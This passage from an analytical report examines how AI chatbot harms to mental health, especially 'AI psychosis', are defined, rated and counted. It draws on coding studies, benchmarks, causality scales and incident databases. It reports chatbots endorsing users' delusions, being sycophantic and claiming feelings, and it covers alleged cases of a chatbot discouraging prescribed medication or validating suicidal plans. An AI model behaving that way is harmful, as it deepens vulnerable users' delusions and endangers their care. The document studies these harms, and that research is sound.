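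The combined figures therefore depend partly on the share of accounts that came from relatives. Loss of insight appears in 40.5% of all 185 accounts. If three-quarters of the accounts had come from relatives and the rates within each group had stayed the same, it would have appeared in about half.

### Coding the messages themselves

Chat logs should be easier to judge than recollections, since the rater can read what the user and the chatbot wrote. Moore and colleagues obtained the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, which contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. They started with 53 codes and refined them to 28 over three rounds of annotation. Some codes apply to the user (such as expressing suicidal thoughts or treating the chatbot as a person) and others to the chatbot (such as claiming to be sentient or endorsing a delusion). Each code has a written description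 and examples of messages that do and don't fit it.

There were too many messages to code by hand, so the researchers used an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash. For each code, the model scored a message from 0 to 10, using the three messages before it as context. Most codes applied at a score of 7 or higher, but the codes about harm and a few others required at least 9. The researchers then checked 560 messages, 20 for each code, half of them flagged by the model and half chosen at random. Three people rated each message without seeing the model's answer.

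The human raters' kappa was 0.613, using a version of the statistic for more than two raters. Agreement between the model and the human majority was 0.566. As with the support-group accounts, the average hides a wide spread:

| Code | Kappa among human raters |
|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 0.93 |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 0.86 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 0.60 |
| User endorses a delusion | 0.53 |
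| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the ideas | 0.17 |
| Chatbot dismisses counterevidence | −0.07 |

Agreement on a user's delusions was 0.53, almost the same as the 0.52 from the support-group accounts, even though these raters could read the messages. The two studies used different answer options and sampled differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, if reading the messages made delusions easy to recognize, one would expect clearly higher agreement. Raters who can read a message still have to guess whether the writer meant it.

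*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) almost certainly uses the same 20 messages per code as Moore and colleagues, because its kappas, precision and recall all match theirs once rounded. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence. The 2026 paper's definition covers apparent belief in things that are impossible or highly implausible, and excludes jokes, fiction and figures of speech. Agreement between human raters, measured by kappa, was 0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for user messages, which Morrin and colleagues cite as consistent with their own result. But with only 20 messages, a kappa of 0.53 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.8.

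#### How far the AI annotator moves the count

Of the 560 messages, the human majority marked 191 as positive, and the model flagged 183 of those, a sensitivity of 96%. It also flagged 116 that the majority had rejected, so its positive predictive value was 61%. Half of the sample was messages the model had already flagged, so the random half is a better guide to the model's effect on prevalence. In the random half, the human majority marked 25 of 280 messages as positive, and the model marked 49. Averaged over all the codes, the model marked about twice as many positives as the human majority did.

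That ratio can't be applied to any single code, because each has only ten random messages. But it means that figures such as the 15.5% of user messages coded as showing delusional thinking depend on the annotator as well as the users. For two sensitive codes, the researchers read every flagged message and removed the false positives. They upheld 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. This check couldn't find messages that the model had failed to flag.

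The human majority isn't always a reliable standard either. In one message, the chatbot begged a distressed user to put down a knife. The model and one human rater coded this as discouraging violence against others. The other two raters disagreed, and on review the researchers thought the message was about self-harm. In another message, the chatbot wrote that it could feel the user's feet on the earth. Two of the three raters decided this didn't misrepresent its abilities, but the researchers later concluded that they were probably wrong.

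Moore and colleagues say their codes describe what happened in these logs and do not classify a log as delusional. Many of the codes also fit harmless conversations. A high rate of metaphysical talk in someone's messages would therefore not be a diagnosis, even if every rater agreed on every message.

### Coding only the chatbot

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses the same logs to test chatbots. It draws on 589 stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages long, from 18 users. The model under test receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. An AI judge, GPT-5.1, scores the reply on one of 16 codes for chatbot behaviour. The test then moves on to the user's next real message, so the model's reply doesn't affect what follows. The resulting rates cover model behaviour and include no user signals or harm outcomes.

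Its numbers depend heavily on which codes go into a category. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 15.6% on the "delusional" category, but it endorsed a delusion in only 1.2% of the replies scored for that code. The category also includes metaphysical themes, which appeared in 41.1%. Human raters in the earlier study agreed very well on metaphysical themes in chatbot messages (0.85) and less well on endorsing a delusion (0.60), which is closer to harm.

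The cut-offs also changed. In the earlier study, a reply needed a score of 9 to count as facilitating self-harm or violence. DelusionEval requires only 5, so the two rules could give different rates for the same replies.

DelusionEval's main text gives the earlier agreement with human raters as 0.566, but that figure is for Gemini. In a comparison on the 16 chatbot codes, Gemini had a higher kappa than GPT-5.1 (0.562 versus 0.509) but lower raw accuracy (77.9% versus 79.8%), so the choice of judge depends on which statistic is used. Presumably GPT-5.1 marked more messages as negative, which raises both its accuracy and the agreement expected by chance when most messages are negative.

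### Clinicians rating replies

OpenAI also reported in its October 2025 post that psychiatrists and psychologists had reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses to serious mental health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. They rated responses rather than users, so their agreement is not evidence for or against the 0.07% estimate.

OpenAI calls this reliability "fair" but doesn't report kappa, and the percentages alone are consistent with a wide range of kappa values. If the clinicians judged half the responses desirable, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they judged 80% desirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

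The disagreement doesn't necessarily undermine OpenAI's finding that its newer model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o. Random errors by raters usually make two models look more alike, so the true gap could be larger. That holds only if the clinicians didn't know which model wrote each response, and OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether they knew.

Rating errors also aren't always random. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts scored AI responses on mental health. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement suited to numerical ratings, was 0.269, which means that about 27% of the variation in scores came from real differences between the responses. The experts agreed least on the items with the highest stakes, and where one scored high, others consistently scored low. The paper attributes this to different clinical frameworks.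 Adding raters would average out careless errors but wouldn't resolve a disagreement about what good care is.

Clinicians can agree more when the task is narrower. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among clinicians who had trained together on its scoring guide. According to the paper, narrower questions and a step-by-step structure helped AI judges reach a similar level of agreement with the clinicians. In the validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions. Real conversations might be harder to score.

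Training has limits as well. The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations with adolescents, did two rounds of practice ratings. The practice helped, but they still had trouble deciding when a chatbot should ask about risk and when asking would introduce a worry that the teenager didn't have.

### What counts as sycophancy?

Many accounts of AI-associated psychosis blame the chatbot's sycophancy. Experts disagree about what counts as sycophancy, even though, unlike a delusion, it is entirely in the text. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, asked 106 researchers in the field to rate 24 chatbot behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184.

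Reliability rises to 0.960 when the ratings of all 106 experts are averaged. The two figures are consistent, since the average of *n* raters with individual reliability *r* has a reliability of *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). By this formula, three experts would reach 0.40, and it would take 18 to reach 0.80. Most evaluations use far fewer than 18, so their results may depend on whom they happened to recruit. The high reliability of the average shows that another large group of similar experts would rank the behaviours in much the same order, even though its members would disagree with each other just as much.

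The experts generally rated siding with a user's opinions or claims as sycophantic, whether the chatbot did it openly (an average of 1.13) or by selective framing and omission (1.20). For behaviour directed at the user as a person, they rated open forms, such as unwarranted praise, as much more sycophantic (1.15) than subtler ones, such as a deferential tone or leaving out unwelcome feedback (0.14, close to neutral).

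Raters may disagree about whether a chatbot has validated a delusion. Suppose a user writes that his neighbours have bugged his flat, and the chatbot replies that this must be frightening and asks how he is sleeping. One rater may call the reply sycophantic because it leaves a false claim uncorrected, while another may see it as comfort for a frightened man. If the case definition requires the chatbot to have "validated" the belief, the first rater would count him as a case and the second would not.

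Published tests differ in the same way. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with a chatbot openly giving in to a factual error, while only one covered subtle deference to the user's abilities. They also note that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

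## When is a harm attributable to a chatbot?

Raters could agree that a woman was psychotic and that a chatbot had endorsed her delusion, and still disagree about whether the chatbot harmed her. A case definition for chatbot harms therefore needs a rule for deciding when a harm is attributable to the chatbot. The loosest rule requires only that the harm followed chatbot use. A stricter one requires that the chatbot contributed to it, for example by strengthening a delusion the person already had. The strictest requires that the harm would not have happened without the chatbot, which lawyers call the but-for test.

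Suppose that 1,000 people become psychotic within three months of starting to use a chatbot heavily. For 700 of them, the illness would have taken the same course without the chatbot. Another 250 would still have become ill, but the chatbot made the episode longer or more severe. The remaining 50 would have stayed well. A rule that counts everyone who became ill within the three months gives 1,000 cases. A rule that requires the chatbot to have caused or worsened the illness gives 300, and a rule that requires it to have caused the illness gives 50. Researchers can count only the 1,000 directly, because the other two numbers depend on what would have happened without the chatbot.

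Existing counts differ in how they attribute harm. The AI Incident Database uses a loose test, accepting alleged harms in which an AI system is implicated. At Vanderbilt, Bergson and colleagues counted cases in which chatbot use had worsened psychosis. Requiring that the illness would not have begun but for the chatbot would exclude most of their 28 cases, since 18 were amplifiers and only three were catalysts.

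The but-for test is also less precise than it sounds. If a chatbot brings on an illness six months early, the case passes the test when the outcome is defined as "psychosis this spring" but fails when it is defined as "psychosis at any time". If someone became ill only because lost sleep and chatbot use combined, removing either one would have prevented the illness, so the case counts under both causes. Separate tallies of harm from chatbots and from lost sleep can therefore add up to more than the number of patients.

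### Coincidence among 800 million users

Between 15 and 100 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year, according to *Understanding Psychosis*, a fact sheet from the US National Institute of Mental Health. At those rates, 120,000 to 800,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would develop psychosis in a year even if chatbots had no effect.

The fact sheet doesn't name the studies behind its range, but other evidence fits it. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of adults, all published before ChatGPT existed, and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. Psychiatric News' *Early Identification of People With Psychosis Linked to Educating Outpatient Providers* reports higher rates from five American health systems.

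| Source of the rate | New cases per 100,000 a year | Expected among 800 million people |
|---|---|---|
| NIMH, low end | 15 | 120,000 |
| Jongsma and colleagues, pooled | 26.6 | 213,000 |
| Psychiatric News, ages 30 to 59 | 46 | 368,000 |
| Psychiatric News, ages 15 to 29 | 86 | 688,000 |
| NIMH, high end | 100 | 800,000 |

The rates differ partly because the studies found their cases in different ways. Jongsma and colleagues report that studies using population registers found about two and a half times as much schizophrenia as studies of people arriving at a clinic for the first time. Nearly four-fifths of the studies they reviewed were European, while ChatGPT's users are all over the world, so even the pooled figure is only a rough guide. All the figures leave out relapses, but a definition that covers psychosis that "begins or worsens" would also include coincidental relapses.

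These totals can't be subtracted from OpenAI's weekly 560,000, which may include people who have been ill for years.

Vaccine safety officials face the same problem on a smaller scale. *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2013) calculated that if 10 million people were vaccinated, about eight would develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, within six weeks by chance. At the pooled rate above, about 300 of 10 million people would develop psychosis in that time.

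A vaccine is given on a known date, so a short window after that date excludes most coincidences. Someone who uses ChatGPT every week is always within a week of using it, so a rule such as "onset within a week of chatbot use" would include almost every weekly user who became psychotic, whatever the cause. Measuring from first use helps, but among 800 million people about 25,000 would still become psychotic by chance in their first six weeks.

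Requiring heavy use reduces the number further but introduces a different error. If 1% of users, or 8 million people, use ChatGPT heavily, about 2,100 of them would develop psychosis in a year at the pooled rate. But heavy users are not a random sample. NIMH lists disrupted sleep, social withdrawal and unusually intense ideas among the signs that often appear before psychosis, and a person with those signs is more likely than most to be talking to a chatbot late at night. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the illness worse. If enough people in the early stages of psychosis became heavy users to triple the rate in that group, researchers would find about 6,400 cases and might conclude that heavy use triples the risk, even if it had caused none of them.

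Officials often compare the number of events reported after a vaccine with the number they would expect from background rates, and investigate if there are more than expected. *Demonstration of background rates of three conditions of interest* describes this use in Ontario. The comparison is useful for spotting possible side effects, but it is poor evidence that the vaccine caused them. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested it on outcomes that vaccines don't cause. In large databases, between 20% and 100% of these outcomes looked like side effects, depending on the analysis. Adjusting for age and sex reduced the false alarms but did not eliminate them.

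The comparison would be weaker still for chatbots. If chatbots raised the incidence of psychosis by 1%, there would be 1,200 to 8,000 extra patients a year, a number far smaller than the uncertainty in the background rate. Au Yeung and colleagues also point out that nobody has data on the many people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm. Without that data, researchers can't calculate a rate for heavy users or compare it with the rate for other people.

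### Separating the event from its cause

Vaccine researchers usually decide whether an event happened before deciding what caused it. The Brighton Collaboration, an international network, writes case definitions for events after vaccination, and these address only whether the event happened. The definitions have levels of diagnostic certainty. *Neonatal seizures* instructs users to begin at the lowest level and move up as long as the evidence meets the criteria for the next one. Reports with too little information go into a separate category. A report at the highest level is very likely to describe a real seizure, but the level does not indicate whether a vaccine caused it.

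Brighton definitions also leave out the time since vaccination. *Stillbirth* (Tavares Da Silva, Gonik and colleagues, 2016) puts the time window in the analysis instead, for the same reason that outbreak investigators leave a suspected exposure out of their case definition.

The German surveillance report *Adverse events following immunisation with a meningococcal serogroup B vaccine* applies both steps. For events of special interest, the investigators used Brighton definitions, where these existed, to establish how certain the diagnosis was. They then assessed causality with a WHO scheme, in which the link to the vaccine can be consistent, inconsistent or indeterminate. A link is indeterminate when the report contains enough information but the evidence doesn't favour either conclusion.

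The Shah and Morrin patient shows why chatbot cases also need to separate the evidence that a harm occurred from the evidence that the chatbot contributed to it. Psychiatrists examined him and observed him for weeks, so his psychosis is about as certain as a psychiatric event can be, but the chatbot's part in it is doubtful. A worried wife might instead send a brief message that is weak evidence of her husband's psychosis, along with a transcript in which a chatbot plainly urges him on. A single scale from "suspected" to "confirmed" would have to put both cases somewhere in the middle.

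Doctors sometimes use one name for a condition and another for the form of it that has a particular cause. After some COVID-19 vaccinations, they saw blood clots together with a low platelet count. *VITT Pathophysiology* uses "thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome" for this combination, whatever triggered it, and "vaccine-induced thrombotic thrombocytopenia" for a form that follows certain vaccines and involves a particular antibody. Psychiatrists could not confirm a chatbot-induced form of psychosis this way because they have no antibody to look for.

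In *Risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination*, the haematologists who identified cases did not know who had been vaccinated. A psychiatrist reviewing records of possible psychosis could likewise work from notes with all mentions of chatbots removed. Removing these mentions would be awkward when the delusion is about a chatbot, but an editor could replace "ChatGPT" with "a friend" or "the radio" and see whether the psychiatrist's rating changed.

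### Causality scales

One common method for judging whether a medicine caused a harm is the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. A rater judges whether the drug's role was certain, probable, possible or unlikely, or puts the report in one of two other categories if the information is incomplete or unusable. Roughly, "possible" means the timing fits but a disease or another drug could also explain the event, and "probable" means such explanations are unlikely.

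The choice of scale and cut-off changes the count considerably. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017), four specialists assessed 48 suspected drug reactions with this system and with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Each case received two ratings on each scale, for a total of 96 ratings per scale.

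| Ratings counted as drug reactions | WHO-UMC | Liverpool tool |
|---|---|---|
| Definite only | 8 | 3 |
| Definite or probable | 19 | 32 |
| Definite, probable or possible | 49 | 57 |

Including "possible" reactions raises the WHO-UMC count from 19 to 49. Some studies include them, such as *Performance of a trigger tool for detecting adverse drug reactions*, which looked at older hospital patients. Surprisingly, the flowchart produced less agreement than the looser system, with a kappa of 0.27 against 0.61. The four specialists disagreed most about particular questions in the flowchart, and all of them felt it steered them towards "probable" when they thought a case was definite. Breaking a causal judgement into small steps doesn't improve agreement much if raters answer one of the steps differently.

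A single answer can also change how a case is classified on the Naranjo scale, an older points system. *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* (Hariri, 2026) describes a 27-year-old soldier who developed persecutory delusions about three and a half months into treatment that included cycloserine, a drug known to cause psychosis. The case scored 4, or "possible", after losing a point because his other medicines might have caused the delusions. If other causes had been ruled out, the score would have been 7, or "probable". The paper is also inconsistent about the score, which its abstract gives as 5.

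On this scale, an event that follows exposure earns two points, another plausible cause subtracts one, and a total of 1 is enough for "possible". If someone scored the English patient as though ChatGPT were the drug, he would get two points for timing and one for improving after his doctors restricted it, and lose one for the mushrooms, cocaine and ketamine. His total of 2 would put him in the same category as the soldier, although the English patient's doctors think the drugs are the more likely cause. A count of "possible" chatbot harms would be hard to distinguish from a count based on timing alone.

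These scales judge individual reports, but officials rarely act on a single report. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* explains that it usually takes several reports to identify a safety signal, and that the centre assesses a series of cases by the Bradford Hill criteria, which include the strength and consistency of an association. According to *Importance of Examining Incidentality in Vaccine Safety Assessment*, WHO's manual on vaccine reactions also includes population evidence among its six criteria for individual cases, alongside timing, biological plausibility and alternative explanations. Almost no such evidence exists yet for chatbots, so a rater following the manual would have to leave that criterion blank.

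### Stopping and restarting

The best evidence about a drug's effect on one patient often comes from stopping it (dechallenge) and, in rare cases, giving it again (rechallenge). If a rash fades when the patient stops the drug and returns when she restarts it, coincidence is unlikely.

Ms. A believed that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. Her psychosis returned after she went back to the chatbot, which resembles a positive rechallenge, but according to Pierre and colleagues, almost everything else changed at the same times as her chatbot use.

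| | First episode | Recovery | Relapse three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, which encouraged the belief | No use reported | GPT-5, mostly without encouragement |
| Sleep | A 36-hour deficit, then another sleepless night | Sleep medication as needed | Short of sleep after air travel |
| Methylphenidate (a stimulant) | Taking it | Withheld | Restarted |
| Venlafaxine (an antidepressant) | Taking it | Tapered | Restarted |
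| Antipsychotic | None | Cariprazine, after two others | Stopped |

Any of the factors listed in the table could explain the relapse, alone or in combination. The chatbot is probably the weakest candidate, since Ms. A found the newer model "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues accept that her second episode supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. But they conclude from her chat logs that ChatGPT clearly helped her delusions form in the first episode. Her first admission could therefore count under a contribution rule even if her second did not.

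Even for the first admission, the logs don't show that the chatbot started the episode. Ms. A already had the idea that her brother might have left behind an AI version of himself. She pressed ChatGPT to "unlock" information about him and encouraged it to be imaginative. It warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. Logs like these can show who introduced an idea and who developed it, but not whether she would have reached the same conclusion without the chatbot.

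She first lost sleep because she was on call as a medical professional, but she spent the following night awake with the chatbot. If heavy use keeps people up and lack of sleep makes them psychotic, then sleep loss is one of the ways a chatbot does harm. A rater who listed it as an alternative cause would exclude part of the chatbot's effect.

Shah and Morrin's patient had only the first half of the test. His doctors wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan, and his grandiose ideas receded over two weeks in hospital, but he was also taking olanzapine, sleeping properly, seeing a psychologist and staying off psychedelics. He later refused olanzapine and continued to improve, which suggests that he didn't need it by then, but the improvement could still have come from avoiding the chatbot, the passage of time or abstinence from drugs. Shah and Morrin report that the conversation he shared with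 them began after the drug use, and he had used AI at home and at work for years without such trouble. Both facts suggest that the drugs were the trigger.

His refusal of olanzapine in the emergency department is a separate harm, and the case for attributing it to the chatbot is stronger. He cited the chatbot's advice, which is good evidence that it contributed to the refusal. This is weaker evidence for the but-for test, because he refused the same drug weeks later, after his care plan had restricted chatbot use, and so might have refused it the first time without the chatbot's advice.

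Researchers could not ethically ask a recovered patient to resume using a chatbot to see whether the psychosis returned. But people stop and restart on their own, and Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that doctors ask how patients responded to periods without the chatbot. The answers need careful interpretation because a delusion, unlike a drug that leaves the body at a known rate, may persist long after the conversation that reinforced it. If a patient stays ill after deleting the app, that doesn't show the app was harmless.

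### People who were already ill or had taken drugs

Researchers can reduce these uncertainties by excluding anyone with an earlier mental illness or recent drug use. The remaining cases have fewer obvious alternative explanations and bear more directly on whether a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic. Some exclusions are reasonable in a study of that question. The English patient, for example, had taken 10 grams of mushrooms and would be a poor test case.

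The number of cases removed by excluding people with an earlier illness depends on how "earlier illness" is defined. Excluding people with earlier psychosis would leave 17 of Vanderbilt's 28 patients, those in their first psychotic episode. Excluding everyone with an earlier psychiatric hospitalization would leave 12, excluding everyone with a history of outpatient treatment would leave four, and excluding everyone with a history of psychiatric medication would leave three. Similarly, among the 95 people who described their own experience in the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, excluding those with any psychiatric diagnosis would remove 52, but excluding only those with psychotic disorders would remove eight.

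Excluding people with earlier psychosis may not make the remaining count more accurate. Suppose that 10 million ChatGPT users have had psychosis before and 20% of them relapse each year, while the other 790 million develop it at the pooled rate of 26.6 per 100,000. If chatbots raise the risk in both groups by 5%, they cause 100,000 extra relapses and about 10,500 extra first episodes. Exclusion would then miss about nine-tenths of the harm. It would not improve the positive predictive value either, because chatbots would be responsible for just under 5% of the cases in each group. Exclusion would help if chatbots raised the risk by a larger proportion in healthy people than in those with earlier psychosis, but nobody knows whether they do.

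The relapse and risk figures in that example are invented, but the point also applies to medicines. A drug that triggers seizures mainly in people with epilepsy is still dangerous, and a safety system that excluded those patients would miss most of the harm.

Exclusions for drug use have a similar problem, because "drug use" covers very different things. Ms. A was taking a prescribed stimulant at a dose that many people take without becoming psychotic. Pierre and colleagues' list of possible contributing factors also includes cannabis, family history, recent stress and caffeine. Excluding people with any of these factors would leave hardly anyone.

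A strict exclusion rule can also favour the cases that investigators know least about. Pierre and colleagues suspect that some people whom the press described as previously healthy had risk factors that a careful clinical history would have revealed. Ms. A had no history of psychosis or mania, so a short news story might have presented her as a healthy professional who became psychotic because of a chatbot. Her doctors took a full history and found depression, anxiety, stimulant use, lost sleep and a lifelong tendency to magical thinking. Under a strict rule, investigators would count her case if they had only the news story, but exclude it if they had the hospital notes.

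## What counts as an AI incident?

The two best-known public counts of AI harms are the AI Incident Database, an archive run by human editors, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both draw on news stories and court filings, most of which are not backed by hospital notes. By autumn 2026, the database had issued about 1,800 incident numbers, while the monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards. Much of this tenfold gap comes from their different definitions of a case.

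### The AI Incident Database's test

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. An editor who receives a news story or a court filing asks five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Is an AI system identifiable, even if the exact model is unknown?
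3. Did the system help to produce the harm?
4. Is there harm or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essentials?

Because the definition covers alleged harms, editors record what a source claims without ruling on whether it is true.

The editor's third question is whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the AI system. Atherton and McGregor call this a but-for question, but it is looser than the legal but-for test. If a chatbot turned a man's mild relapse into three months in hospital, an editor could count the case even though he would have relapsed anyway. Most of the 18 Vanderbilt cases in which a chatbot amplified a patient's symptoms would probably qualify too, if someone published an account of each.

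Editors sometimes seem to accept even less. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users* page includes Incident 1688, about a 15-year-old in Argentina who allegedly discussed a planned school shooting with ChatGPT before police intervened. The editors write that public reporting doesn't establish what ChatGPT answered or whether it helped. That evidence seems insufficient to answer the but-for question.

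A near harm is a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm if something outside the system had not interrupted it. In one of the guide's examples, a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't qualify, because the built-in safeguard worked. By the same rule, an exchange in which a chatbot urges a man to stop taking his medication can count if his wife talks him out of it, but usually can't if the chatbot's own safeguards catch the problem.

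Chatbots also have a separate rule, under which a false or offensive reply is not enough to count as an incident. The editor looks for something more, such as a user who relied on the reply, a psychological injury or a credible near harm. Repeated harmful interaction, leaked private information and unauthorized actions can also qualify. The additional element can be minor. In Incident 1635, ChatGPT reportedly gave a couple the wrong hours for a ropeway in Japan, which left them stranded after a hike. Because they relied on the answer and suffered for it, the incident adds one to the total, the same as a death would.

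### Reports, issues and variants

In the AI Incident Database, a "report" is a source document, and one incident can have many. The database's *OpenAI* page lists 44 reports for the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, whose suspect had earlier described gun violence to ChatGPT. The OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026) lists 37 related lawsuits and eight deaths. All of this counts as one incident. A single document can also belong to several incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6693*, a New York Times article, is attached to two, so adding up the report counts would include it twice.

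An "issue" is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced the category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because reports of risks without an event were piling up in the review queue. One of their examples is research showing that small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software. Nobody had yet exploited the weakness, so it was not an incident.

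The same paper introduced the "variant", a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. Editors group variants under the first incident, which could shrink the total considerably. In 2025, the families of Adam Raine, 16, and Zane Shamblin, 23, each alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged or validated their son's suicidal plans. The editors gave the deaths separate numbers, 1192 and 1259, which the guide permits when grouping would obscure distinct people or places. The two may also have used different versions of ChatGPT. But a stricter editor could have filed the second death as a variant of the first, which would have lowered the total by one.

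### One death and half a million estimated users

A death with a date and a source is an incident, but a statistic about many unnamed people usually isn't, however large it is. By default, Atherton and McGregor exclude aggregate claims that editors can't resolve into identifiable events, and they file studies that report only a pattern as issues. Under these rules, OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania is at most an issue, because it doesn't identify a specific person or injury.

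The AI Incident Database lists "Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions" as Incident 1253 and dates it to the day OpenAI published its figures. The editors also had WIRED's report that some users ended up in hospital, divorced or dead after long conversations. But the record doesn't list these cases as separate events with their own dates and places.

The record is about a year older than the current guide, which may explain the mismatch. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to clean up old records in planned batches, and Incident 1253 was still listed in late November 2026. But it also fits awkwardly with the older rules. In 2022, McGregor and colleagues gave an article about deepfakes in online relationships as an example of a non-incident, because it lacked a specific case.

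Reclassifying the record as an issue would lower the incident total by one, while counting every user in the record would raise it by hundreds of thousands.

The rule on aggregates can also keep better evidence out of the incident total. The Vanderbilt study found 28 cases of AI psychosis, but its published results are mostly group figures, so under the guide it would probably count as an issue rather than an incident. A newspaper interview with one of the 28 could add an incident, even though the reporter would know less about the patient than the study's raters did.

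### Seven lawsuits, and how many incidents?

On 6 November 2025, lawyers filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned suicides and three other mental health crises, according to The Star's *'Artificial evil'* (2025). Under the guide, a lawsuit is evidence about an event rather than a new event, and editors usually separate incidents that have different victims and dates. The suits should therefore count as up to seven incidents, each dated to when the harm occurred.

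The editors followed this rule for Shamblin, whose parents brought one of the suits. They created the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1259* (2025) on 8 November but dated it 25 July, the day he died.

Another plaintiff, Jacob Irwin, was already in the AI Incident Database. He had been hospitalized after ChatGPT affirmed his theory of faster-than-light travel, and the editors had created *Incident 1151* from a newspaper story months before he sued. His lawsuit should add a report to that record without changing the number of incidents. The page of incidents involving ChatGPT users names Shamblin and Irwin but none of the other five people, whom the editors may have filed under other labels.

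The editors could also have treated the suits as a group. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106* puts several people under one number, including a man who reportedly misused ketamine on ChatGPT's advice, another whom police killed, and several patients whom doctors committed against their will. Courts group cases too, and Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes a coordinated proceeding in California state court in which survivors are now pursuing their claims.

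| What someone counts | Total from the seven lawsuits |
|---|---|
| Coordinated court proceedings | 1 |
| Records in the OECD monitor | At least 2 |
| Deaths | 4 |
| New incidents under the database's rules | At most 6 |
| Lawsuits | 7 |

Each total could be right for some purpose. A court administrator needs the first, for example, while a coroner needs the third. Readers can misread a total if they see "incidents" in a headline and assume the word has only one meaning.

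### The OECD's definitions and its monitor

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reproduces the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads" to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The phrase "harm to the health of a person" is broad enough to include mental health, though the definition doesn't mention it separately, and the OECD's incident monitor has a "psychological" label among its types of harm.

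The two schemes differ most over near misses. If a wife stops her husband from acting on a chatbot's dangerous advice, the event can count as an incident in the AI Incident Database but is a hazard under the OECD definitions. Comparing the two incident totals therefore means comparing a count that includes near misses with one that should exclude them.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor classifies events automatically. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The software then classifies each article separately and gives the event the most common label. An event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if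 two of its three articles are classified as hazards. The label can therefore depend on how journalists wrote the story.

Some of the labels assigned by the OECD's software don't fit the OECD's own definitions. In OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025), the software classifies a study of the chatbot's replies as an incident, partly because such replies "could lead to injury or death", which is close to the definition of a hazard. The explanation also mentions a lawsuit over a suicide, but the study is not evidence about that death. The AI Incident Database's guide excludes failures that occur only in testing by default.

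The automated explanation in OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025) makes a more serious error. It treats OpenAI's estimate as a measure of harm and as evidence of a causal link between ChatGPT and that harm. The company's data are a user signal and don't show how much harm occurred or whether ChatGPT caused it.

#### Splitting and merging

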